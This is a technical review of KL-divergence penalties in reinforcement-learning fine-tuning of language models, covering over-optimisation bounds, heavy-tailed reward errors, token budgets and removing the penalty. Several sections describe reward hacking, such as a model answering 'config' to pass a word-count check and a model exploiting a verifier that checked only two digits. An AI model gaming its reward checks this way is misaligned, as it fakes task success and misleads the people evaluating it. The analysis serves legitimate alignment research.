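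where Z is the average of exp(reward/β) over the base model's responses. Aouad and colleagues assume that gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If zero stands for the base model's average reward, then Z = exp(σ²/(2β²)), and the inequality becomes

gain ≤ β · K + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β, so the tightest limit comes from the β that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is β = σ/√(2K), where both terms equal σ√(K/2). Adding them gives

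gain ≤ σ√(2K)

A KL divergence of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 2 standard deviations, and 8 nats allows at most 4. Best-of-n sampling comes close to this limit if it ranks responses by the gold reward itself. With n = 1,000, its KL is 5.91 nats, so the limit is 3.44 standard deviations, and the average gain would be 3.24.

This argument doesn't involve a proxy reward. Even a policy optimised directly against the gold reward would gain less from each extra nat of KL, so a reward curve that flattens as KL grows isn't in itself a sign of over-optimisation.

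### The limit set by preference data

For the other half of the law, Aouad and colleagues imagine a large pool of possible responses, each with its own gold reward. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of responses without knowing which prompt will come up. The policy then sees the prompt and has to choose a suitable response using only those comparisons.

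M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the new prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the top response among the roughly 2pM that it knows something about. Much the same calculation as before, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, limits the average gain to

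σ√(2 · ln(1 + 2pM))

Whichever of the two limits is lower applies. The same upper limit holds if the annotators' choices are noisy.

The parameter p stands for the overlap between prompts. If p is 1, every response suits every prompt, and comparisons made for one prompt are useful for all the others. If p is 0.001, a million comparisons are only as useful as a thousand would be with full overlap. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylised measure of how well preference data generalises across prompts, and do not estimate it for any real dataset.

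They advise letting K grow with log(pM). A thousandfold increase in data, which raises pM from 1,000 to 1,000,000, doubles the useful budget from about 6.9 to 13.8 nats. For best-of-n sampling, this means going from 2,700 samples to 2.7 million. The limit on the gain, σ√(2K), rises by only about 40%, from 3.7 to 5.3 standard deviations.

These numbers are only approximate. To prove that a policy can achieve gains of this order, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which gives their full ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked response from a random subset of the suitable ones. This guarantees a gain that depends on log(p√(2M)), whereas the upper limit depends on log(1 + 2pM). For 1,000 comparisons and p = 1, these logarithms are 3.8 and 7.6 nats, so the theory leaves the right budget uncertain by a factor of two, and by more when there is less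 overlap.

The theory also doesn't explain why gold reward falls when a policy moves too far from the base model. In the proof, the proxy reward is the expected gold reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, a larger KL budget can never lower the average gold reward, and KL beyond the useful budget adds no gold reward. A decline requires a proxy with errors that optimisation amplifies. Trained reward models have such errors, but log(pM) does not determine how much damage they do.

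### The experiment with 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

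For the evaluation, the researchers used another 128 prompts from the same collection as the 1,000, and the Qwen3 model generated 8,192 responses to each. They optimised against each proxy by best-of-n sampling and, separately, by reweighting the responses in proportion to exp(proxy reward/β), which approximates the optimum of the penalised objective. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any strength of optimisation.

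This peak grew with √(log M) almost exactly as the law predicts. With best-of-n and the smallest proxy size, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance between ten proxies with different amounts of data, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all settings, including runs where noise changed a third of the labels, the law explained between 95% and 99% of the variance.

The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. Plain log M explained 99.0% in the first of those comparisons, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did. The two functions are hard to tell apart because they are almost linearly related for M between 600 and 300,000. The tests without noise favoured the square root for the two larger proxies. The law also fitted well even though the gold rewards were not quite normally distributed. In the four prompts that the researchers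 examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

The experiment tested the advice about K much less thoroughly. The fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. Best-of-8,192 has a KL of only 8.0 nats, while log M for the largest dataset is 12.6, so if p were close to 1, the predicted budget would lie outside the range of the experiment. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for every prompt, so their result may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons.

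The experiment tested whether the reward model generalised to unseen prompts, but it did not train a policy. Both methods selected separately from the responses to each test prompt, so no behaviour had to carry over between prompts. Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences as future work. Limits on how well a trained policy carries over to new prompts involve a different quantity, the number of training prompts.

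### Preference training without a reward model

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearrange the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward as β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, plus a constant for each prompt. This lets them fit the policy directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

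*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three of these algorithms and seven values of β. Instead of a gold reward, it measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, using a set of evaluation prompts. This win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. With the larger KL budgets, it often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

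Gao and colleagues' RL curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL, the shape of their best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The win rates are therefore good evidence that performance rises and then falls as KL grows, but weaker evidence for the RL curve's specific formula.

The paper's explanation is that too many different policies fit a finite set of preferences equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains one vote for the first over the second and one vote for the second over the first. DPO's loss then depends only on the ratio of the first two responses' probabilities. A policy that gives each of them 0.5 has the same loss as one that gives nearly all its probability to the unrated third response and splits the rest equally between the first two.

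### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The limit σ√(2K) relied on Z, the average of exp(reward/β), being finite, as it always is when the reward is normally distributed. But in a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. If the reward is distributed this way, Z is infinite for every β, and K puts no limit on the average reward.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed but gold reward is not, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero, with almost no gain in gold reward.

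Suppose the reward model sometimes overrates a response of ordinary quality by t points, and the base model produces such a response with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises that probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward rises by about 10/t · t = 10 points, whatever t is, but its gold reward stays the same. The table gives the resulting KL(policy || base), the KL for errors with a lighter tail, where the base model's probability is e⁻ᵗ, and the Rényi divergence for the heavy-tailed case.

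| Size of error, t | Base model's probability, 1/t³ | Policy's probability, 10/t | KL (nats) | KL with the lighter tail | Rényi divergence, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.00029 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

With the heavy tail, a policy that exploits larger errors has a smaller KL, whereas with the lighter tail, gaining 10 points of proxy reward always requires about 10 nats. A policy with a KL of 0.00029 nats can't have gained much real quality, since the limit on that gain, σ√(2K), is then 0.024 standard deviations.

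This result shows that such policies exist, but RL may never find them. A training run that samples a few million responses would almost certainly never produce one with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so it could not reinforce it. Kwa and colleagues write that the outcome depends on training dynamics. They worry more about runs that hold KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because the policy can then trade quality for ever more extreme reward errors without exceeding the target.

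They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. In one test, they searched for token sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would score unusually highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but was extremely unlikely under the base model. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward at a KL of 13.35 nats, which is a very small gain for such a large divergence. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

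If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and gold reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as β shrinks. Gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so one of those conditions must have failed there. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent of quality. Errors might, for instance, be large for mediocre responses and small for excellent ones. The highest proxy rewards would then go mainly to mediocre responses, even if the errors were light-tailed.

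Replacing KL with Rényi divergence can close the loophole. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the logarithm turns even an enormous ratio into a modest number. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio first and takes the logarithm afterwards, so it rises in the table as KL falls. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the reward for a broad family of heavy tails. In the paper's experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward model, penalties of this kind kept proxy and gold reward closer together than a KL penalty did.

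### When a KL bound limits reward hacking

A reward of 0 or 1 from an automatic check cannot have a heavy tail, but it can be wrong, for example when a program passes the available tests and fails on other inputs. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting such errors. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse what a KL penalty can do about reward hacking. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks.

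Training starts at the reference model, where KL is zero and the verifier accepts a share p₀ of responses. Idealised gradient ascent never lowers the penalised objective, so the acceptance rate minus β · KL stays at or above p₀. The acceptance rate cannot exceed 1, and therefore

KL(policy || reference) ≤ (1 − p₀)/β

A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits how much the probability of any event can change. For hacks, it gives

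change in the probability of a hack ≤ √(KL/2)

Both quantities are averages over the training prompts, and the KL is the sequence KL.

This guarantee is weak at the coefficients in common use. With p₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the KL can reach 12.5 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound above 2 nats. To guarantee that hacks become at most 10 percentage points more common, the KL must be no more than 0.02 nats, which requires β = 25. At that β, with an initial acceptance rate of 0.5 on every prompt, the optimal policy would raise acceptance only to 0.51, so the penalty would prevent nearly all learning.

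A KL budget limits how often a policy can hack the reward, and the limit is tighter if the reference model rarely hacks. The KL over whole responses is at least as large as the KL over whether a response is a hack. With a KL of 2 nats, a policy can hack at most 18% of the time if its reference hacks once in a million responses, but up to 95% of the time if its reference hacks once in ten. So a KL bound keeps hacking rare only when the reference model rarely hacks and the KL is small.

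Even then, the bound applies to the size of the change, not its direction. The verifier gives correct responses and hacks the same reward, so on any one prompt the optimal policy keeps them in the same ratio as the reference model. On hard prompts, hacks can far outnumber correct responses. If the reference model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and hacks it once in 1,000, the optimal policy's hack rate approaches 91% as β shrinks.

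Moya and colleagues turned this observation into an impossibility result. They compare two worlds in which the correct responses and the hacks trade places. The verifier's rewards, the reference model and the training record are identical in both, so any method that relies only on these makes the same update in both. If that update reduces hacks without reducing correct answers in one world, it reduces correct answers without reducing hacks in the other. Therefore, no setting of the KL penalty can guarantee fewer hacks and at least as many correct answers.

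Training can turn out worse than the optimum suggests. In one experiment, a small language model had to replace digits in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. The prompts included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. The researchers first trained the model on equal numbers of correct answers and wrong answers that the verifier accepted, along with some responses that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers checked whether a random quarter of the accepted responses were actually correct and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of responses to test prompts were correct.

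The impossibility result rules out a guarantee for every possible fault, but a method may still work for the faults that occur in practice. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalised the squared size of the reward's gradient instead of the KL. They reasoned that true quality seldom changes sharply between similar responses, so a sharp peak in the proxy reward is probably an error. The gradient penalty did better than a KL penalty with a learned reward model, with rule-based rewards for mathematics and with a language model as the judge. It does not help with every fault. If a verifier accepts everything, the gradient is zero and the penalty corrects nothing. Moya and colleagues also tested a toy problem in which hacks became more common despite the gradient penalty.

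### Tuning the penalty in instruction following

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026), Yoon, Seo and colleagues compared a range of KL coefficients with another remedy for reward hacking. Their training prompts combine a request with constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, but the program does not check whether the response answers the request. One model, asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, learned to reply with just "config".

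The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B using GRPO with seven values of β from 0 to 0.05. They tested it on IFBench, a separate benchmark of the same kind, and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate response quality from 1 to 10. Their own method, CALIF, adds a bonus to the verifier's reward. The table shows results for the base model, CALIF and two of the seven β values.

| Training | Constraints satisfied (%) | Response quality |
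|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.22 | 3.98 |
| Verifier reward, β = 0.001 | 41.44 | 2.16 |
| Verifier reward, β = 0.05 | 23.00 | 3.98 |
| CALIF, β = 0.001 | 28.78 | 4.01 |

A strong enough KL penalty restored response quality but left an improvement of only 0.78 points on the constraints. CALIF kept an improvement of 6.56 points at about the same quality. The sweep covers one small model, so the size of this difference may not carry over to others.

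CALIF uses the same frozen reference model as the penalty. Before RL starts, the reference model answers each request once with the constraints and once without. A program then calculates each answer's per-token probability as a response to the request alone, and the two values set the ends of a range. During training, a response that satisfies at least one constraint earns a bonus of 0.1 if its own value falls within that range, and nothing if its value is above it. When the researchers instead rewarded higher probability without a ceiling, the trained model wrote long, repetitive responses with an average quality of 1.91.

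The choice of prompt may explain why CALIF kept more of the gain. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model on the full prompt, including the constraints, so it discourages the changes needed to satisfy them. CALIF instead measures whether the response is still a plausible answer to the request. Even without a KL penalty, CALIF improved constraint satisfaction and largely preserved quality.

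Yoon and colleagues also trained five model configurations and tested them on three other benchmarks, whose instructions include requirements that no simple program can check. Training on the verifier's reward alone improved on the base model in 14 of 45 comparisons, while CALIF did so in 40. Both methods used a KL coefficient of 0.001.

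## Token budgets and per-token KL on Countdown and multiplication

When a program can score every answer exactly, errors in the reward aren't a reason to stay close to the base model. Setlur, Yang and colleagues raise another possible reason in an appendix to *e3*, a paper mainly about training reasoning models to make good use of more tokens than they had in training. They varied the training token budget, which is the maximum response length allowed during RL. On one task, a larger budget went with a smaller KL per token, and they cautiously suggest that the smaller KL should help on unseen prompts.

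### Checking an answer and finding one

In Countdown, the model must combine a list of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, which takes a search through combinations that can each be checked with a few sums. In an example from *e3*, the model had to make 466 from 14, 37, 56, 61 and 65. It tried one combination after another, compared each result with 466, and found 37 · 14 − 56 + 65 − 61 at its 24th numbered step, after repeating several of its failed attempts.

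The other task is multiplying two five-digit numbers. A wrong product looks much like a right one, and fully checking it requires multiplying again or dividing, which is about as hard as the original problem.

Setlur and colleagues call this difference a verification-generation gap, meaning that a model may check answers more reliably than it produces them. The gap is large on Countdown and small on multiplication. It also depends on the model, since a model that never checks its work can't benefit from checks being easy. The multiplication model, an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, rarely checked its intermediate steps. So the researchers made a second version that, before RL, was fine-tuned on solutions from two stronger models that did check their steps. This version would work out 8 × 347 digit by digit and then confirm the result as 2,400 + 320 + 56. RL increased how often the second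 version checked its work, but not how often the original did.

### Why more attempts help only if checking works

The paper explains the value of checking with what it calls the pᵏ model. Let p be the probability that a single attempt fails, and let k be the number of attempts in a response. If the attempts are independent and the model always recognises a correct answer, the response fails only when every attempt fails, so

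probability of success = 1 − pᵏ

With p = 0.9, one attempt succeeds 10% of the time and ten attempts succeed 65% of the time.

The formula assumes that the model checks its answers perfectly. If it instead accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and submits the first answer it accepts, half of the answers it accepts are wrong, because wrong answers are nine times as common as correct ones. More attempts cannot raise its success rate above 50%. If it accepts answers by tossing a coin, the limit is 10%, the same as for a single guess. The table counts a response with no accepted answer as a failure.

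| Attempts, k | Perfect checking | Accepts 90% of correct and 10% of wrong answers | Accepts half of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 10% |

RL can therefore improve a policy by lowering p (better guesses) or by raising k (more guesses). Setlur and colleagues studied this choice in a toy problem. At each step, the policy either stops or picks one of 100 actions, only one of which is correct. At the start, it is likely to stop early and very unlikely to pick the correct action. An update on a failed response lowers the probability of everything the policy did in that response, including stopping, so the average response grew from 15 actions to 45. Once the policy was finding the correct action often enough, the probability of that action rose quickly and responses became shorter again. When the researchers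 left out the updates from failed responses, neither length nor reward increased.

They observed a similar effect in a language model on Countdown, where updates on wrong answers moved probability away from ending the response and towards continuations such as "Wait", which begin another attempt. The training token budget limits this shift because a response that runs out of tokens before reaching an answer gets no reward.

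### Lower per-token KL with a larger budget

Setlur and colleagues trained on Countdown with budgets of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and on multiplication with budgets of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. On Countdown, the per-token KL from the base model was lower with a larger budget throughout training. On multiplication, it was roughly the same for all three budgets. The appendix does not give the direction of the KL or the method of averaging. The KL is presumably the reverse KL on training prompts.

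Their explanation is that a policy with a large token budget can chain skills the base model already has. It guesses and checks much as before, but for longer, so RL doesn't have to change individual tokens as much. A policy with a small budget can make only a few guesses, so RL has to improve them.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose every attempt takes 40 tokens, the base model's attempts succeed 10% of the time, the base model gives up after half of its failed attempts, and checking is perfect. One policy has a token budget for one attempt and learns to succeed 65% of the time, which requires a KL of at least 0.89 nats, or 0.022 nats per token. Another policy has room for ten attempts. Its guesses are no better than the base model's, but it never gives up before the tenth, so it also succeeds 65% of the time. Each decision to carry on adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and an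 average response includes about 5.5 of these decisions and 260 tokens. Its per-token KL is therefore 0.015 nats, about a third lower than the first policy's.

However, its sequence KL is 3.8 nats, more than four times as high. So even if the explanation is entirely correct, the policy that changes each token less can still have moved further from the base model in its distribution over whole responses.

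### Response length as a confound

The token budget can affect both the total KL and the number of tokens it is divided by. Suppose responses average 400 tokens with a KL of 0.02 nats per token in the 512-token run, and 1,600 tokens with 0.01 nats per token in the 2,048-token run. The sequence KLs are then 8 and 16 nats, so the total doubles even though the per-token KL halves. These numbers are also invented, because the appendix doesn't report response lengths alongside the KL curves. Without the lengths, we can't tell from the published result which Countdown run stayed closest to the base model in sequence KL.

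Response length might also explain the difference between the tasks. If multiplication responses did not get much longer when the budget allowed it, there were few extra tokens to dilute the average, and the per-token KL would stay about the same for that reason alone. This is quite plausible, since a model that rarely checks its work is unlikely to use many extra tokens.

A small budget may also raise the KL directly. If the base model's responses are often longer than 512 tokens, the policy has to learn to write shorter ones, which moves it away from the base model. *e3* describes this effect in separate runs on mathematics problems, where too small a budget taught the model to stop early with a wrong answer. If the same happened here, the higher KL in the 512-token run would partly reflect pressure to be brief rather than the quality of the model's guesses.

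The comparison between the tasks has other weaknesses. Both runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001, but several other settings differed:

| Setting | Countdown | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.2-3B that other researchers had already fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| Prompts per batch | 128 | 256 |
| Responses per prompt | 8 | 16 |
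| Sampling temperature | 0.6 | 1.0 |

None of this explains the trend within Countdown, where the budget was the variable of interest, but it makes it harder to attribute the difference between Countdown and multiplication to the verification-generation gap. Comparing the original multiplication model with the one that had learned to check its steps would have been much cleaner, because the arithmetic is the same and the settings are nearly the same. If the gap is the cause, the step-checking model's per-token KL should fall as the budget rises. Setlur and colleagues trained this model with a budget of 4,096 tokens, but their KL comparison covers only Countdown and the original multiplication model.

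### Where in a response the KL occurs

A per-token average also doesn't show how the KL is distributed within a response. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, used responses that RL-trained models had written to MATH-500, a set of held-out competition problems. At each position, they compared the RL model's next-token probabilities with those of its base model, given the same preceding text. Both forward and reverse KL peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards. Only the reverse KLs add up to a sequence KL here, because the RL model wrote the responses.

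This pattern alone could produce the Countdown result. Suppose the opening of a response contributes 4 nats and every later token contributes 0.005. A response of 400 tokens has a total of about 6 nats, or 0.015 per token, and one of 1,600 tokens has about 12 nats, or 0.0075 per token. The average halves even though the policy has changed by the same amount at every position. Comparing the runs over the same positions, for instance the first 400 tokens of each response, could show whether a larger budget leads to smaller changes.

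The opening tokens also strongly affected accuracy. Wang and colleagues searched for short openings that made a base model's answers to the same problem agree, then forced the model to start every response with the best one. For Olmo-3-7B, this was a full stop (which completes the last sentence of the prompt), a blank line and the word "Okay". With this opening and no change to its weights, the base model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL-trained version. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, which also matched RL.

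RL had made these openings more common by itself. The probability of the Olmo opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and that of the Qwen opening from 0.04 to 0.58. The Olmo change can account for most of the improvement in accuracy, but it requires a KL of only about 0.68 nats. Olmo's responses with this opening averaged 6,700 tokens, so the change would add 0.0001 nats to the per-token KL, which would hardly be visible in a training log.

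Over thousands of tokens, small values at later positions can still add up to more than the values at the opening. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba found in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) that later changes can also affect accuracy. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions of it on responses to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL. It compares each model with the average of the two, is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, which was more tightly constrained. On average, it was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end, but individual responses had large values scattered throughout.

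The team then tested how much these positions mattered by generating responses with the base model and substituting the RL model's next token only where the two models differed substantially. With SimpleRL, substituting about 38 tokens per response, or 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the level of the RL model. With DAPO, substituting about 280 tokens, or 8%, raised it from 8% to over 44%. Conversely, when the RL model generated the responses, replacing 29 of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's brought accuracy back to about 8%. Many of the substituted tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader.

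Two opening tokens were enough for Olmo-3-7B, while Qwen2.5-32B needed dozens or hundreds of substitutions spread over the response. Training data may partly explain the difference. Late in pretraining, Olmo saw many synthetic reasoning examples, 83% of which begin with "Okay", so that one word could trigger a whole style of working. Wang and colleagues confirmed that such links come from the data by replacing "okay" with "chicken" in part of Olmo's training data and retraining the model. Starting with "Chicken" then raised accuracy to 37%, compared with 2% for a model retrained on the unedited data.

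Different patterns of change can also produce the same per-token average. In *Sparse but Critical*, two DAPO runs with a smaller model differed only in how much a single update could raise a token's probability. The run with the tighter limit changed fewer positions than the other run but altered the most affected ones more. Either run could therefore have the higher per-token average, depending on whether the number of changed positions or the size of the largest changes had more effect.

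Wang and colleagues' results don't establish that the KL on Countdown was also concentrated in the opening. They studied RL that starts directly from a pretrained model, whereas both models in the Countdown and multiplication runs had already been fine-tuned. They also found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, which belongs to the same family as the 3-billion-parameter model in those runs.

Their study does offer some support for the other half of the *e3* account, that extra tokens help when the model uses them to check its work. The "Okay" opening lengthened Olmo's responses from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens on average, but length alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. Some other openings led to responses about twice as long as the "Okay" ones, with lower accuracy than no fixed opening. When the researchers cut all responses off at the same length, "Okay" was better at every limit from 1,000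 tokens up. Phrases that signal checking appeared in 97% of the responses beginning with "Okay" and 5% of those beginning with "To", another opening they tried.

### The inference to unseen prompts

Setlur and colleagues conclude that models which make better use of the verification-generation gap should do better on unseen prompts, especially with more tokens at test time. This conclusion depends on the premise, which they attribute to prior work, that models generalise better when they deviate less from their base. They did not test this by comparing the KL of the Countdown runs with their performance on new problems.

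The prior work they cite, *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and colleagues, 2019), contains no such argument. It presents a method for summarising groups of news articles by selecting sentences from them. The method learns a reward function from scored summaries, then uses RL to train a new policy from scratch for each group of articles. It involves no pretrained language model, so there is no base model to stay close to. Each policy is used on a single input, so only the reward function has to generalise. One of the reward function's features is a divergence, but it is measured between the words of a summary and the words of the articles.

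The citation may be a mix-up with the over-optimisation study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. That study does concern KL from a base model, but it did not test generalisation to unseen prompts either. The argument is also peripheral to *e3*. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version is about extrapolation to longer responses and does not mention KL.

The claim may be true even without a source, but applying it to Countdown requires knowing what "deviates less" means. The 2,048-token run should generalise best if it means a smaller change per token, but the prediction could be the opposite if it means a smaller sequence KL, depending on the response lengths.

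Results on one set of prompts may not even carry over to the same problems with different instructions. Wang and colleagues tested their RL-trained models with two prompt templates. RL raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 72% to 87% with one template, but only from 55% to 58% with the other. An RL-trained Olmo-3-32B scored 90% with the template from its training and 54% with the other one. When they supplied the "Okay" opening along with the unfamiliar template, its accuracy rose to 92%. The model could evidently still solve the problems, but the way it had learned to begin depended on the wording of the prompt. Measuring KL with only the training template would not reveal that dependence.

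### Larger budgets on mathematics problems

*e3* does test different training budgets on unseen prompts, in a separate set of runs. Setlur and colleagues trained models with budgets of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on the easier problems in a mathematics dataset. They then tested the models on AIME 2025, whose problems are considerably harder, allowing responses of up to 32,000 tokens.

The model trained with a 4,000-token limit did best when the test also allowed only 4,000 tokens, but it gained nothing from raising the test limit from 8,000 to 32,000. The model trained with an 8,000-token limit made the best use of longer responses, and it beat the 16,000-token model at a test limit of 16,000, though it had never written responses that long in training. The researchers attribute the 16,000-token model's weaker result to noisier updates, which are common when a single reward has to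 cover a very long response.

The paper reports no KL curves for these runs, so we can't tell whether the model that generalised best was also the closest to its base. The runs do count against a simple extension of the Countdown result, in which a larger budget always lowers per-token KL and a lower per-token KL always improves performance on unseen prompts. If both were true, the 16,000-token model should have come first. Since it didn't, either at least one of these relationships didn't hold, or the noisier updates outweighed their effect.

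The choice of training problems also mattered, but its effect depended on the test. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, a model trained on problems of all difficulties solved 58.9% of held-out problems from the same mixture, while one trained on only the easy problems solved 54.3%. On AIME 2025 with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the order was reversed, and the model trained on easy problems did best, even though the hard training problems included a few from earlier AIME competitions. *e3* argues that hard problems need long solutions, so with a budget of 8,000 tokens the policy mostly learns that long attempts fail. A single KL value for each model could not have predicted both rankings.

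The final recipe, which combines these findings, trains Qwen3-1.7B on easy problems with a budget of 8,000 tokens and then on harder ones with 16,000. This raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 43.8% on AIME 2025 and from 22.2% to 24.7% on HMMT 2025, another competition. To keep the policy exploring, Setlur and colleagues also loosened the limit on how much each update can raise a token's probability. The Countdown and multiplication runs stopped reinforcing a token once its probability had risen by 20% relative to the policy that generated the response. The final recipe raised this limit to 50% in the first stage and 35% in the second, where 50% had made training unstable. The KL coefficient was still 0.001.

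## Long training runs: removing, resetting or relaxing the penalty

A KL coefficient of 0.001, the value in the *e3* runs, has little effect early in training, when a nat of divergence brings much more reward than it costs. Later nats bring less. Suppose the average reward rises by 0.02 · √KL, the general shape that Bai and colleagues observed. At 1 nat, moving further gains reward at a rate of 0.01 per nat, ten times the cost. The two are equal when

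0.02 / (2 · √KL) = 0.001

which happens at 100 nats, after a total gain of 0.2. If the policy moves beyond that point, the penalty pulls it back. Halving β moves the balance point to 400 nats and the gain to 0.4, but more training against the same reference with the same β does not move it at all. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about the exact optimum: the influence of the reference "never vanishes no matter how long we train".

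Researchers who train for hundreds or thousands of steps have therefore dropped the KL penalty, reset the reference model, or weakened the penalty on some tokens.

### Removing the penalty

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) justify dropping the penalty in a few lines of *DAPO*, a widely copied recipe for training reasoning models. They argue that RL from human feedback aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, whereas a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can diverge significantly from its initial distribution, so they consider the restriction unnecessary. This is a reason to think a penalty might get in the way, but not a reason to think the divergence would be harmless. Their training curves show response length, reward, entropy and token probability, but not KL.

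Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO reached 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. The paper breaks the gain down into five changes: ignoring responses that hit the length limit, loosening the limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability, gradually penalising overlong responses, averaging the loss over all tokens in the batch, and skipping prompts that the policy always or never solves. Removing the KL penalty is not one of them, and the paper does not specify whether the 30% baseline had a penalty, so the 20-point gain is not evidence for removing it.

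DeepSeek's own RL run on the same base model scored 47% after twice as many steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that run used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The two runs also differed in data, batch size and many other respects.

Yu and colleagues report that the final reward on the training problems often correlated little with accuracy on validation problems, which they interpret as overfitting. So a policy trained without a penalty can overfit even when the reward is reliable. They did not train a penalised policy for comparison, so it is unknown whether one would have overfitted less.

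Ackermann and colleagues tested removing the penalty alone on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models with β = 0.05 and with β = 0, and measured accuracy on held-out problems.

| Model and reward | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, rule-based check | 44.2% | 52.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, rule-based check | 72.4% | 72.9% |
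| 0.5 billion parameters, language model as judge | 24.2% | 20.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, language model as judge | 55.5% | 1.9% |

With the rule-based check, removing the penalty helped the smaller model and made almost no difference to the larger one. With a judge that the policy could fool, removing it severely harmed the larger model. One would expect this if the penalty mainly protects against reward errors.

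Another of their runs suggests that long training without a penalty can reduce accuracy on hard questions even when a program checks the answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH for 1,000 steps and grouped the test questions by how well the initial model did on similar ones. Without a penalty, accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. With a penalty on the gradient, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. The gradient penalty is not calculated from the base model, but it may still have kept the policy closer to it. There is no way to tell without KL values for the two runs.

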